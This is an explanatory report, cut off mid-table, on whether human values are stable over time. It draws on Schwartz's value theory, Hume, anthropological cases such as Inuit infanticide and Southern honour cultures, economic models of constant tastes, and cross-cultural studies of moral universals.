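# Are human values stable over time? Lasting values, changing preferences and cultural fashion

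## What it means to call a value deep, and what would count as stability

Human values are the general aims and ideals, such as security, kindness or independence, that guide people's choices across many situations. Philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists have long disagreed over whether they last. Many Enlightenment writers thought that costumes and customs change while the passions that move people stay the same. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, replied that people unmodified by the customs of some particular place have never existed. Part of this dispute is about evidence, but much of it is about what "deep" and "stable" mean.

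A parent in the 1920s might insist on obedience at table, in church and at school, while a parent in the same town a century later might let the child argue back, choose their own clothes and give up the piano. Both say they are acting for the child's good, which raises the question of whether their values differ or only their methods.

*From obedience to autonomy changes in traits desired in children, 1924-1978* (Alwin, 1988) compares two surveys of Muncie, Indiana, the town that the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd made famous as "Middletown". The Lynds asked in the 1920s which qualities people most wanted in children, and another team repeated the survey in 1978. Over that half-century, adults came to value obedience to parents and institutions less, and qualities linked to a child's autonomy more.

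### Value, preference, attitude and norm

This report gives separate meanings to four words that people often use interchangeably. A *value* is a general aim or ideal that guides a person's choices across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz adds in *Basic Human Values* that each person ranks values by importance, so two people can both care about security and still choose differently when it conflicts with something else.

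A *preference* is someone's ranking of particular options, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) writes as "A prefers X to Y". In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) describes the preferences that economists study as also "total", meaning that they take in everything the person considers relevant. A total preference therefore depends on what someone cares about, what they believe and what they can afford, and a change in any one of these can reverse it.

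An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of a particular thing, such as a policy, a group or a practice. Schwartz illustrates this with the European Social Survey of 2002–03, in which more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to the values of conformity and tradition tended to disagree, while those who gave more weight to universalism or hedonism tended to agree.

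A *social norm* is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Unlike a private taste, a norm belongs to a group. *Values* (2015), an overview of the psychological research, describes norms as guidelines about what people must do to count as doing the right thing.

The example of the 1920s parent includes all four. This parent prefers an obedient child to one who argues, disapproves of the neighbour whose son answers back, lives among people who expect children to keep quiet at meals, and aims for the child's safety and welfare. The preference, the attitude and the norm could all reverse over a century while the aim stayed the same.

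Behavior is a poor guide to whether a value has changed. Weininger's *Paradoxical Pathways* draws on 137 in-depth interviews and a smaller set of observations to examine how American parents put their values into practice. Middle-class parents said they wanted their children to be self-directed, but subtly controlled them. Working-class and poor parents put more weight on conformity to authority, yet tended to leave their children a great deal of freedom. An observer who inferred parents' values from how much they supervised their children would have been wrong about both groups.

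A *value instantiation* is a concrete act or practice that people take to express a general value. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which equality covered different things in Turkey than elsewhere in Europe. People in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less, and in Turkey the two had a slight negative association.

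### Schwartz's ten basic values

Most psychologists who measure values use Schwartz's scheme. He derives ten basic values, each with its own goal, from three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with others, and ensuring that groups survive. He arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, but pursuing one value makes it harder to pursue those on the opposite side.

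Two oppositions structure the circle. The first is between *openness to change*, which covers self-direction (choosing, creating and exploring for oneself) and stimulation (novelty and challenge), and *conservation*, which covers security, conformity (holding back impulses that would upset others or go against their expectations) and tradition. The second is between *self-enhancement*, which covers power and achievement, and *self-transcendence*, which covers benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Hedonism, the tenth value, has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

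The scheme leads to predictions that could turn out false. Someone who seeks novelty should find it hard to honour old customs at the same time, and someone intent on personal success should often neglect people who need help. Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations fit the circle. He also had researchers in 18 countries add items they thought were missing, and no eleventh value emerged. He concedes that no test can prove the list complete. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, divides the same circle into 19 values instead of ten.

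The circle does not specify which acts express which values. Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil and Britain to match concrete acts to abstract values, choosing from six at a time. For 86 of 137 acts, both groups clearly favoured the value the researchers had intended, which suggests that the abstract words mean much the same in both places. One exception was "Living your own life and not following the crowd", which 83% in Britain linked to freedom and 84% in Brazil linked to self-discipline, which Schwartz places among the conformity values on the far side of the circle. Such clear national differences were rare, but when the same team asked students in three countries for their own examples, people within each country disagreed widely, so sharing a culture does not guarantee that people understand a value in the same way.

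### Four senses of "deep"

When people say that deep values persist while customs change, they may mean by "deep" that the values are more general than the customs, that people want them for their own sake (philosophers call such values *final*), that all humans share them, or that people would stand by them on reflection. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

| Sense of "deep" | Test | Finding that would count against it |
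|---|---|---|
| General | See whether the value predicts a person's choices at home, at work and in politics | It predicts choices in one setting only |
| Final | Ask whether the person would still want it if it brought nothing else | The person drops it once it stops serving some further aim |
| Universal | State it precisely enough that a society could lack it, then look in societies with little contact with one another | A well-documented society whose members do not hold it |
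| Reflectively endorsed | Give people the relevant facts, the opposing arguments and time to think, then ask again | Many people give it up |

A value can be deep in one sense and shallow in another. A person may choose where to live, whom to marry and what work to do on the basis of money, yet want money only for the safety and status it buys. For that person, wealth is a general value but not a final one. A father's love for his daughter is final but not general, because it concerns one person. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) describes a similar distinction in the psychologist Milton Rokeach's list of values, which separates "terminal" values such as self-respect and pleasure from "instrumental" values such as politeness and courage that help people reach them.

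Reflective endorsement can differ from the other three senses of depth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking. Similarly, the wish to outrank one's neighbours might appear in every recorded society even if most people, thinking calmly, would prefer not to have it. Reflective endorsement is also the hardest sense to test. Philosophers define a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those that would survive full information and clear, calm thought, but the encyclopedia notes that there is no easy way to infer them from the person's actual preferences.

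The word "universal" is also ambiguous. Rokeach held that all people have the same 36 values but rank them differently, and Schwartz likewise allows that people differ substantially in the weight they give to his ten. On this reading, a society could move conformity from the top of its ranking to the bottom and still have every value on the list. The claim that universal values are stable is therefore quite weak unless it also covers their ranking, which would make it much bolder.

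The two parents probably differ in the general sense. Obedience and independence look like instances of conformity and self-direction, which lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so the change in Middletown was more than a change of manners. However, what parents want in a child need not be what they live by themselves. In the final sense the two parents may well agree, but that depends on why the parent of the 1920s wanted obedience, which neither survey covered. Suppose that parent wanted it only because a defiant child would lose a job or come to harm. Then obedience was a means, and the parent of the 2020s could share the end. If the earlier parent would have wanted obedience even if it protected nobody, the two disagree about ends as well.

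### Stability in a person, a population and the species

A value is stable in a *person* if the same individual gives it about the same importance at 25 and at 60. It is stable in a *population* if its average importance, or the share of people who put it first, stays level from decade to decade. It is stable across the *species* if people hold it in every society and period with usable records.

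A population's values can change even if no individual's values do. Suppose 80 of a town's 100 adults rank obedience above independence, and no one in the town ever changes their mind about this. Sixty years later, nearly all of those adults have died, and only 30 of the town's 100 adults put obedience first. The whole drop comes from people with different values replacing those who died.

The town's average can also stay the same while every resident changes. This would happen if everyone became more attached to security with age and the mix of ages stayed the same. The two towns would look alike in a survey taken on one date, because in both of them the old care more for order than the young do. For this reason, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed the same Dutch people for twelve years.

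Neither result settles anything about humans as a species. A society might keep a value for a thousand years that its neighbours never held. And even if Schwartz is right that the same ten values and the same conflicts among them recur everywhere, which of them a nation puts first could still change greatly over time.

### Claims that cannot fail

The claim that deep values are stable is circular if "deep" means "has not changed". A historian might see that the demand for obedience has faded and class it as surface custom, then see that parents still care for their children and class that as a deep value. If the historian concludes that deep values have survived, that conclusion follows from how the historian sorted the values, and no evidence could count against it.

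Rokeach's well-regarded definition of values as "enduring beliefs" about which conduct or state of life is preferable can make the claim that values are stable circular. Read strictly, it makes a fleeting value a contradiction in terms. Rokeach evidently did not read it so strictly, since he also devised a method for changing people's values by confronting them with the gap between their ideals and their behaviour. Researchers can avoid the circularity by first identifying deep values with one of the four tests, using evidence from the earlier date, and only then checking whether those values changed.

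A subtler version explains each change by assuming a deeper value that stayed the same. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, the economist Robin Hanson lists changes he has seen in his lifetime, including the growing attention that parents must give their children and the decline of religion and patriotism. He accepts standard decision theory, the formal account of rational choice, in which an agent revises its beliefs but never its basic preferences. He argues that the "values" that changed must therefore have been subgoals serving some deeper constant. One candidate he offers is the wish for the respect of one's associates.

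That wish would explain strict parents in a town that admires strictness and lenient parents in a town that admires leniency, but it would have explained the reverse just as well. Hanson puts the idea forward tentatively and doubts that many people would embrace it. It could be made testable. If respect were the constant, few people should keep an old value when doing so badly hurts their standing, so finding many committed dissenters would count against the idea.

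A value can also seem universal because it is described vaguely. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn wrote that Zuni culture prizes restraint while Kwakiutl culture encourages individuals to show off, but that both peoples share a universal value because they prize their own culture's norms. Geertz called this "sheer evasion". Any two societies with norms would share that value, even if they agreed on nothing else. He thought the problem was general, because a definition of "religion" or "marriage" with enough content to be interesting won't fit every society, and broadening it until it does leaves it saying almost nothing. He demanded that a proposed universal have real substance, rest on identifiable biological, psychological or social processes, and matter more to a definition of humanity than local differences do.

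Not all anthropologists accept Geertz's view that the search for universals fails on all three counts. Brown (1991), in *Human Universals*, concludes that what is known about universals sets clear limits to cultural relativism. Geertz's argument is also strongest against claims that whole institutions have the same content everywhere. Schwartz's circle is instead a claim about which aims conflict with one another. A society where people who love novelty were also the most devoted to tradition would be evidence against it.

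The claim that both parents act for the child's good can't be tested until someone says what it rules out. It might mean that a parent will give up income, comfort or standing to spare a child lasting harm. A parent who sent a child into dangerous work for wages the family did not need would then count as evidence against the claim.

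## Separating changed values from changed beliefs and circumstances

Parents in the 1920s and the 2020s may raise children differently because they hold different factual beliefs or face different circumstances, so we need to check for both before concluding that their values differ. Two mothers may both want a strong child, but one leaves her baby to cry because she thinks comforting it will make it weak, while the other picks hers up because she thinks the opposite. A father whose son will start work under a foreman at fourteen has a reason to teach obedience that a father whose son will go to university doesn't have.

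People who doubt that humans share any values have often skipped this check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that "the same thing is thought bad by one person and good by another" and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Much of the later argument is about whether people who disagree in this way are judging the same thing.

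### Hume's Rhine and Rhone

In *A Dialogue* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume has a traveller called Palamedes describe the Athenians, disguised as the people of a country named Fourli. Their most admired citizen, Alcheic, married his sister, killed his own child, joined twenty or thirty others in stabbing a friend who had once saved his life, and finally hanged himself. The stabbing is based on the murder of Julius Caesar. When the narrator protests that no civilised people could live like this, Palamedes reveals whom he has been describing. The narrator responds with a disguised description of the French, which Palamedes recognises. In it, men boast of seducing their friends' wives, take pride in serving a tyrant, fight to the death over a joke and lock away some of their children so that another can inherit everything.

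In Hume's dialogue, Palamedes concludes that moral judgements rest mainly on fashion, custom and law. The narrator replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, yet both rise in the same mountain and gravity moves both. Only the slope of the ground differs. He then looks for the beliefs and circumstances behind each Athenian custom. An Athenian who left a newborn to die would say that he loved the child and thought the poverty it would inherit from him a greater evil than a death it could not dread or feel. People who admired Caesar's killers thought that private violence was the only way to remove a tyrant too powerful for the law. Hume writes that clear proof that assassination does great harm would have changed their minds.

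That last claim can be tested. If two groups differ only in what they believe, giving both the same evidence should bring their judgements together. If one group gives up the belief but keeps the judgement, the difference probably lies in what they value. The test has a weakness, because people also adopt beliefs to defend judgements they have already made. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, describe intuitionist psychologists, who think that people usually judge by feeling and find their reasons afterwards. On that view, the Athenian may have judged first and brought up poverty afterwards as a justification.

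Hume thought that people have only ever praised a quality because it is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. He thought moral views differ because different qualities are useful or agreeable in different places. A nation at war admires courage more than a nation at peace does. Luxury might ruin a Swiss but encourage industry in a Frenchman or an Englishman, so Berne and London should not have the same laws.

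Hume's treatment of French adultery fits this pattern less well. The French, he says, have decided to give up some of the pleasures of home for ease, freedom and lively company. He calls both ends good but hard to combine, and says that nations lean too far toward one or the other. This example involves no mistake about the facts. The French care about fidelity and company, as their neighbours do, but give them different weights, which Schwartz would count as a difference in values. Hume's argument therefore supports the claim that people everywhere draw on the same list of values much better than the claim that they rank them in the same way.

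Palamedes also objects that people sometimes admire lives that seem neither useful nor agreeable. The Greek philosopher Diogenes tried to need nothing from anyone and indulged himself in public. The French religious writer Pascal refused himself innocent pleasures, professed to despise himself and tried to be indifferent to his closest relatives. Both were widely admired in their own time. The narrator answers that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum, and that people gripped by religious or philosophical enthusiasm likewise live in a different element from everyone else.

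This is a large exception, since Palamedes has just said that modern religion claims authority over every action, word and thought. He says that Pascal embraced his austerities for their own sake. If so, they were final values for him, and correcting his beliefs about heaven would not have removed them. Hume could instead have explained the austerities by Pascal's beliefs, because self-denial is useful to someone who expects an infinite reward for it.

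### Whether two people are judging the same act

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker turned Hume's reply into a research question in his article *Ethical Relativity?* (1939). According to Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Duncker asked whether groups who judge a practice differently also understand it differently. If they understand it the same way and still disagree, their values differ, but if each group has a different situation in mind, their values may be the same.

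Duncker's example was lending at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as the sin of usury and people today accept as ordinary business. Duncker pointed out that people in the ancient world usually borrowed out of desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was profiting from that need. Under capitalism, a borrower often uses the money to make a profit, and the lender takes a share of it. People in both periods could therefore accept the same rule, that nobody should exploit another person's need. Many people are still hostile towards lenders who charge the poor very high rates, which fits this explanation.

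Solomon Asch developed the idea in his textbook *Social Psychology* (1952). He called it "relational determination", meaning that an act's value depends on its meaning, which in turn depends on its context. One of his examples is societies in which sons kill their parents before old age makes them feeble. People there believe that the dead live forever in the condition in which they died. A son who let his father grow frail would condemn him to eternal frailty, so killing him in good health is a duty that the father endorses. Usury involves a change of circumstances and Asch's example involves a difference of belief, but the underlying concern for other people could be the same in both cases.

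It is hard to decide what counts as the "meaning" of an act. Ragsdale applies Duncker's analysis to abortion, where one side generally believes that the fetus is already fully human and the other side generally denies it. But two people can agree on every biological fact about a fetus and still disagree about whether it is fully human, because "fully human" partly means "entitled to the protection that we owe to people". In that case, their disagreement over how to describe the fetus is a disagreement about values. If the meaning of an act includes everything that affects how people judge it, then any two people who judge an act differently must see a different meaning in it, and Duncker's hypothesis can never be proved wrong.

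Researchers can test the hypothesis if they count a difference of meaning only when both sides could state it without first agreeing about right and wrong. One such difference is whether a borrower spent the loan on bread or on a loom. Another is whether people believe that the dead keep the bodies they died with, although nobody can check that belief. Whether a fetus is fully human doesn't count until someone says which facts would settle it.

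### Infanticide among the Inuit

Philosophy students usually meet this argument in James Rachels's textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986). Rachels begins with reports that the Inuit, whom he calls Eskimos, often killed healthy newborns, especially girls, and that no one blamed the parents. The explorer Knud Rasmussen met a woman who had borne twenty children and killed ten of them at birth. Many readers conclude that Inuit parents cared less about their children than other parents do.

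Rachels replies by describing the parents' situation. Food was scarce, and a mother might nurse each child for up to four years, which limited how many she could feed. Families moved constantly in search of food, and a mother could carry only one baby in her parka while she travelled and worked. Men did most of the hunting and often died doing it, so if families had kept all their girls, women would have far outnumbered the hunters who fed them. Rachels adds that killing was a last resort and that couples who could not keep a baby often gave it to a childless couple instead. He concludes that Inuit parents valued their children much as other parents do, but had to make choices that parents elsewhere do not face.

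Adoption is the best evidence in this account, because it shows that parents acted differently when they had another option. A parent who did not care whether the baby lived would have had little reason to find it another home. If Rachels's explanation is right, families with more food should also have killed fewer infants, and the practice should have faded once settlements and stored food made the food supply secure. The explanation would be wrong if well-fed families with neighbours willing to adopt had gone on killing newborns at the same rate.

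The argument is weaker on why parents killed girls in particular. A shortage of hunters affects a whole community over twenty years, and a couple with a newborn daughter may not have had it in mind. They may have thought about who would feed them in old age, followed a rule whose purpose nobody remembered, or thought less of girls. The first two would fit Rachels's claim that the parents shared other people's values, but the third would be a real difference in values. A need to limit the number of children can explain why parents killed some infants, but it doesn't show whether they valued girls and boys equally.

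### Hopi birds and Southern honour

Hume, Duncker and Rachels all reasoned about other people's reports. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, the twentieth-century philosophers John Ladd and Richard Brandt did their own ethnographic fieldwork in Native American communities, partly to investigate moral relativism. Brandt spent time among the Hopi of Arizona and reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that the adults did not object.

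Brandt looked for a Hopi belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death for what they suffer. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans probably differed in their basic attitude to animal suffering. His conclusion carries some weight because he was looking for an explanation that would have removed the disagreement. Still, he was only one observer and may have missed such a belief.

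Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), replies that nobody has described a case like this fully enough to show that the two sides disagree about the same act. Fieldworkers learn about a practice from a limited number of informants, who may not speak for their neighbours, and must then work out what it means to the people who take part. Hopi adults might, for example, have kept quiet because they thought grown-ups should not meddle in children's games. If so, their silence would be little evidence of how they regarded birds. White Americans' attitudes need to be described with the same care, since many white Americans of Brandt's time hunted and fished for pleasure.

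Moody-Adams gives good reasons to distrust any single case. But if no description is ever full enough to show that values differ, then Rachels's account of Inuit parents, which is much thinner than Brandt's account of the Hopi, cannot show that values are the same. The fairer standard is to name the belief or circumstance that might explain the disagreement and then look for it, as Brandt did.

*How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), by John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, uses a case with better measurements, drawn from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research into cultures of honour. In such cultures, a man who does not answer an insult with force loses his standing. Nisbett and Cohen argued that white men in the American South had inherited such a culture. In one experiment, they sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal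 record. In some letters, he had killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In others, he had stolen a car. Employers in the South and West replied more warmly to the killer than Northern employers did, but replies to the thief did not differ by region.

The employers who judged the killing all read the same letter, and none had a personal stake in the fight. Doris and Plakias therefore doubted that ignorance, bias or faulty reasoning could explain the whole difference in their judgments. The employers may still have differed in their beliefs, since those in the South may have thought that a man who ignores such an insult invites worse treatment later. That belief could be true in a town where everybody expects men to fight back.

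In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick answers Doris and Plakias by pointing to how people pick up moral norms and make everyday judgements. Someone who grew up with a norm may apply it quickly, without ever having asked whether they accept it. The employers' letters recorded that kind of quick judgement, so they are better evidence of the values that guided the employers that day than of the values the employers would endorse on reflection.

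There is also a dispute about where honour comes from. Nisbett and Cohen traced it to herding, since thieves can drive off a whole herd in a night, and herders far from any sheriff needed a reputation for violence to protect their animals. This is an explanation by circumstances, much like Rachels's explanation of Inuit infanticide, and it suggests that herders and farmers shared a wish for safety. Demetriou's *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to this theory and treats honour instead as a system of rules for competing over prestige. On Demetriou's account, honour cultures differ from liberal ones in more than surface customs, which strengthens the case that the disagreement is real. (Whether such disagreements count against objective moral truth is a separate question.)

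### Constant wants and changing prices

Stigler and Becker (1977) offer an economic version of Hume's argument in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where they propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. The Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which they reinterpret by comparing tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. In their view, when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes and never settle for a change in tastes as the explanation.

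The proposal depends on a particular idea of what people want. In older theory, a household gets satisfaction directly from the things it buys. Stigler and Becker treat purchases as ingredients from which the household makes the things it really wants, which they call commodities. These can include health, the enjoyment of music or social distinction. In a slightly simplified notation, the household tries to make its utility, *U*, as large as possible, where

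U = U(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ)

and each commodity comes from a production function:

Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ)

Here Zᵢ is a commodity such as health, Xᵢ is the market goods that go into it, tᵢ is the household's time, S is its skills and training, and Yᵢ is everything else that affects the result. The function *U* stays fixed. Shops don't sell these commodities, but each has a "shadow price", the money and time the household needs to make one more unit. Shadow prices can change even when shop prices do not.

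Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker attribute this to growing skill rather than changing tastes. An experienced listener gets more enjoyment from an hour with a string quartet than a beginner does. Practice therefore lowers the shadow price of enjoying music, and people consume more of it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to heroin, they argue. Each use reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more of the drug next time. Users who are not very sensitive to this rising shadow price may take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

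The same structure can explain why someone abandons a style of clothing. Suppose Anna buys one coat each winter from a budget of $100. A striped coat costs $50 and a plain one costs $20. She wants distinction and money left over for other things. She gains one unit of distinction for each of her 100 neighbours who wears a different style from hers, and she always values a unit of distinction as much as a dollar. Her utility is therefore the units of distinction plus the dollars she has left.

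| | Neighbours in stripes | Utility from a striped coat | Utility from a plain coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First winter | 10 of 100 | 90 + 50 = 140 | 10 + 80 = 90 |
| Second winter | 80 of 100 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

Anna buys a striped coat in the first winter and a plain one in the second. The shop's prices stay the same, but each unit of distinction from a striped coat costs her about 56 cents in the first winter and $2.50 in the second. She switches when more than 35 of her neighbours wear stripes. She gives distinction the same weight in both winters, although a shopkeeper would say she had gone off stripes. In the terms used here, her preference between the two coats reversed while the value behind it stayed the same.

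### Whether constant wants could explain anything

The main objection is that a model of this kind can fit any behaviour, because nobody observes units of distinction or musical skill directly. An economist can explain whatever a household buys by supposing that some hidden shadow price changed. If Anna had kept her striped coat in the second winter, the economist could say that stripes had become a way of producing fellowship with her neighbours.

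Stigler and Becker accept part of this. They say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that economists should judge it by whether it leads to more useful results than assuming that tastes vary. That may be a good rule for economists, who might otherwise give up too early, but choosing to look first for explanations in prices is not evidence that human wants have lasted. Stigler and Becker also point out that the music example can be described equivalently by saying that each hour of listening brings more utility as skill grows. The listener comes to want an hour of music more but likes musical enjoyment as much as before, so whether a taste has changed depends on which of the two is meant.

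Other models of fashion explain similar cycles with different wants. *Chunky Shoes* (2013) describes a population in which some people like to stand out and others like to blend in. The nonconformists take up a new style first, "wannabes" follow once it becomes more common, and conformists follow them. In *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (Pesendorfer, 1995), people use new designs as signals in a "dating game", and a monopoly producer launches another design once enough people own the old one. Anna wants distinction, some of the shoe-buyers want to resemble their neighbours, and Pesendorfer's consumers want to attract partners. Each of these wants can produce a style that rises and then gives way to another, so purchases alone cannot reveal which want stayed constant, or confirm Hanson's suggestion that people have always wanted respect.

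To test the model, researchers would have to name the constant want in advance and measure what makes it easier or harder to satisfy, separately from what people buy. They would then need a situation where a fixed want and a changed taste lead to different choices. For example, Anna could move to a town where only 5% of people wear stripes. If she still wants distinction, she should buy stripes again, but if she has come to like plain coats for their own sake, she should keep buying those. Researchers could also ask her which coat she would wear at home, where nobody sees it.

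Stigler and Becker predict that a tax will reduce consumption only a little when a habit is harmful in their sense, and much more when it is beneficial. But they also suggest using people's response to prices to classify habits, and nobody can use the same observation both to classify a habit and to test the prediction. They also claim, more boldly, that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply that people do not care less about a benefit just because it comes later. If people preferred the earlier of two equally certain and equally useful benefits, that would count against the strict version of their theory.

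The same approach could help with the two parents. If parents in the 1920s wanted obedience because it helped a child keep a job, later parents whose children were heading for closely supervised work should have kept wanting it. Weininger's finding that working-class and poor parents valued conformity more fits this prediction. But the finding would also fit a difference in values between classes, so a better test would follow parents whose children's prospects changed.

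### One value, different acts

People can also agree about the facts, face the same situation and share a value, yet act differently because they differ over its instantiations, the acts that express it. People also act the same way because of different values. The results of Hanel, Maio and colleagues suggest that a Brazilian and a British student who both refused to follow the crowd might be acting on different values, but a survey of behaviour would group them together.

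Van den Berg and colleagues describe the steps between holding a value and acting on it. A person has to notice that the value applies, judge what it requires, form an intention and carry it out. Each step can fail or go in an unexpected direction. Someone who cares about kindness may miss an unusual chance to be kind, or may not see that an ordinary habit harms anybody. Values also conflict. A civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty may refuse to speed up a friend's permit, but is unlikely to choose at random between saving that friend and saving a stranger from drowning.

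The link between values and conduct is therefore weak. In the earlier studies that van den Berg and colleagues review, general moral values correlated with particular kinds of moral behaviour at no more than 0.2 to 0.3, so they accounted for at most 4 to 9% of the differences in behaviour. In three studies of their own, van den Berg and colleagues compared people's answers to two standard questionnaires about moral values with what those people reported doing, such as volunteering and following the rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. General values again predicted behaviour poorly, while values worded for the particular situation did somewhat better.

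What people do can therefore change a lot while their general values barely change, and the reverse is also true. These values predict so little that it is hard to call them deep in the general sense. They may guide most choices only loosely, or the questionnaires may measure them badly.

Ragsdale's own research raises doubts about the questionnaires. He asked people to rank the values on Rokeach's list and then to explain what each one meant to them. People who ranked equality high tended to mean something different by it from people who ranked it low. If this is common, some apparent disagreement about the importance of equality is disagreement about what equality is. Hanel and colleagues found agreement between Britain and Brazil by comparing the typical answers of two national groups, which could hide such differences between individuals.

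### The same mind in different conditions

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed another way a shared psychology can produce different customs. They imagined aliens replacing every human with an identical jukebox that chooses its song based on its location, the date and the time. Jukeboxes in the same city would all play the same song, those in another city would play a different one, and the songs would change over the years. An observer might conclude that each city had its own musical tradition, although no jukebox had learned anything from another. Tooby and Cosmides called the human equivalent *evoked culture*, meaning similarities within a group that arise because its members share an evolved psychology and face the same conditions.

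The Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived by hunting and gathering, shared meat with the whole band, but families kept most of the plants they gathered for themselves. Hunting depends a great deal on luck, so a hunter who shares on a good day can eat on a bad one. Gathering depends more on effort, so sharing plants would reward people who did little. A visitor who saw only one of these practices might think the Ache valued equality or self-reliance, depending on which it was, but the same people followed both rules at the same time.

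Rachels's parents understand their situation and choose the least bad option, whereas in evoked culture, conditions can change what people feel is right without anybody working out the reason. Asking people to explain themselves would then be a poor way to find the cause, and it would be better to see what happens when conditions change. An evoked custom should change soon after the conditions do, even among people who have nobody to copy, while a custom that people learn from parents and neighbours can last long after the conditions that produced it have gone.

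Nisbett and Cohen's research on honour offers a partial test. In experiments at the University of Michigan, a man working with the researchers bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Students who had grown up in the South became angrier on average than Northern students, and their stress hormones rose more. The Southerners did not live by herding, and they were studying among Northerners who mostly laughed off the insult. Present conditions alone cannot easily explain the difference, so the Southerners had probably brought part of their reaction from home. Most had left home only recently, though, and the experiments could not show how long the reaction would last or whether they would pass it on to their children.

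## Checking whether any values are shared by all societies

To show that all humans share a value, researchers have to look across many societies, including some that have had little contact with one another. Finding a shared value behind one disagreement, as Rachels tried to do for Inuit parents, isn't enough. Researchers have read anthropologists' descriptions, handed out questionnaires, and asked people to judge stories or play games.

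Each method of looking for shared values can miss something. Anthropologists have described peoples that pollsters never reached, but they recorded what interested them as outsiders. With questionnaires, researchers can ask everyone the same questions, but the people who answer have mostly been to school. Responses to stories and games can reveal judgements that people would not report about themselves, but the situations are artificial.

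### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) proposes that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It takes these problems from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. In some of these situations one side can gain only what the other loses, but in many both sides can gain.

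Their theory, "morality-as-cooperation", covers seven kinds of behaviour. Helping relatives spreads shared genes. Loyalty to a group lets people coordinate, and returning favours and injuries protects them from those who take without giving. The other four settle conflicts with less harm than a fight. A rival can display bravery, defer to someone stronger, divide the disputed goods fairly, or leave them with whoever had them first. Curry and colleagues predicted that people everywhere would call all seven good.

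They tested this on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' writings. They chose societies from six regions to reduce Galton's problem, which is that societies may resemble each other because of common descent or contact. For example, if ten villages learned a rule from the same missionary, they provide closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

Two authors read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and marked whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The two sets of codes agreed only moderately at first, and poorly on fairness, because the third coder had counted ordinary sharing as fairness. After discussing their differences, the coders had 962 judgements from 761 paragraphs, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception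 came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs recorded that they approved of respecting property.

The data support a narrower claim than Curry's announcement, in the University of Oxford's *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". Coders found evidence of 4.4 of the seven values in the average society, and more where anthropologists had written more, so many of the gaps probably come from thin records. But missing evidence doesn't show that a society holds a value. The evidence on fairness comes from only nine societies. If a quarter of the world's societies condemned dividing disputed goods, a random sample of nine would include none of them about one time in thirteen.

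The coding rules also made approval easy to find, since the phrase "property rights" alone counted as a favourable judgement. A society might be indifferent to a behaviour without condemning it, but the coders did not record indifference. Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed explicit cases and saw none.

### A machine reading of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using software to count words. For each value, they compiled one dictionary of words for upholding it and another for violating it, with entries such as "clan" and "incest" for family or "gallant" and "cowardly" for heroism. The software then calculated the percentage of words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics that belonged to each value.

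To validate the method, they compared the software's results with the hand codes for 2,436 paragraphs. The software correctly predicted whether a value was present about 80% of the time. Human coders had found family values in 138 of these paragraphs. The software flagged 110 of them, along with 469 paragraphs in which the coders had found none. The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because marking family values as absent from every paragraph would have been right 94% of the time.

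| Behaviour | Favourable passages, hand-coded | Societies, hand-coded (60) | Same societies, software (60) | All societies, software (256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% | 95% | 90% |
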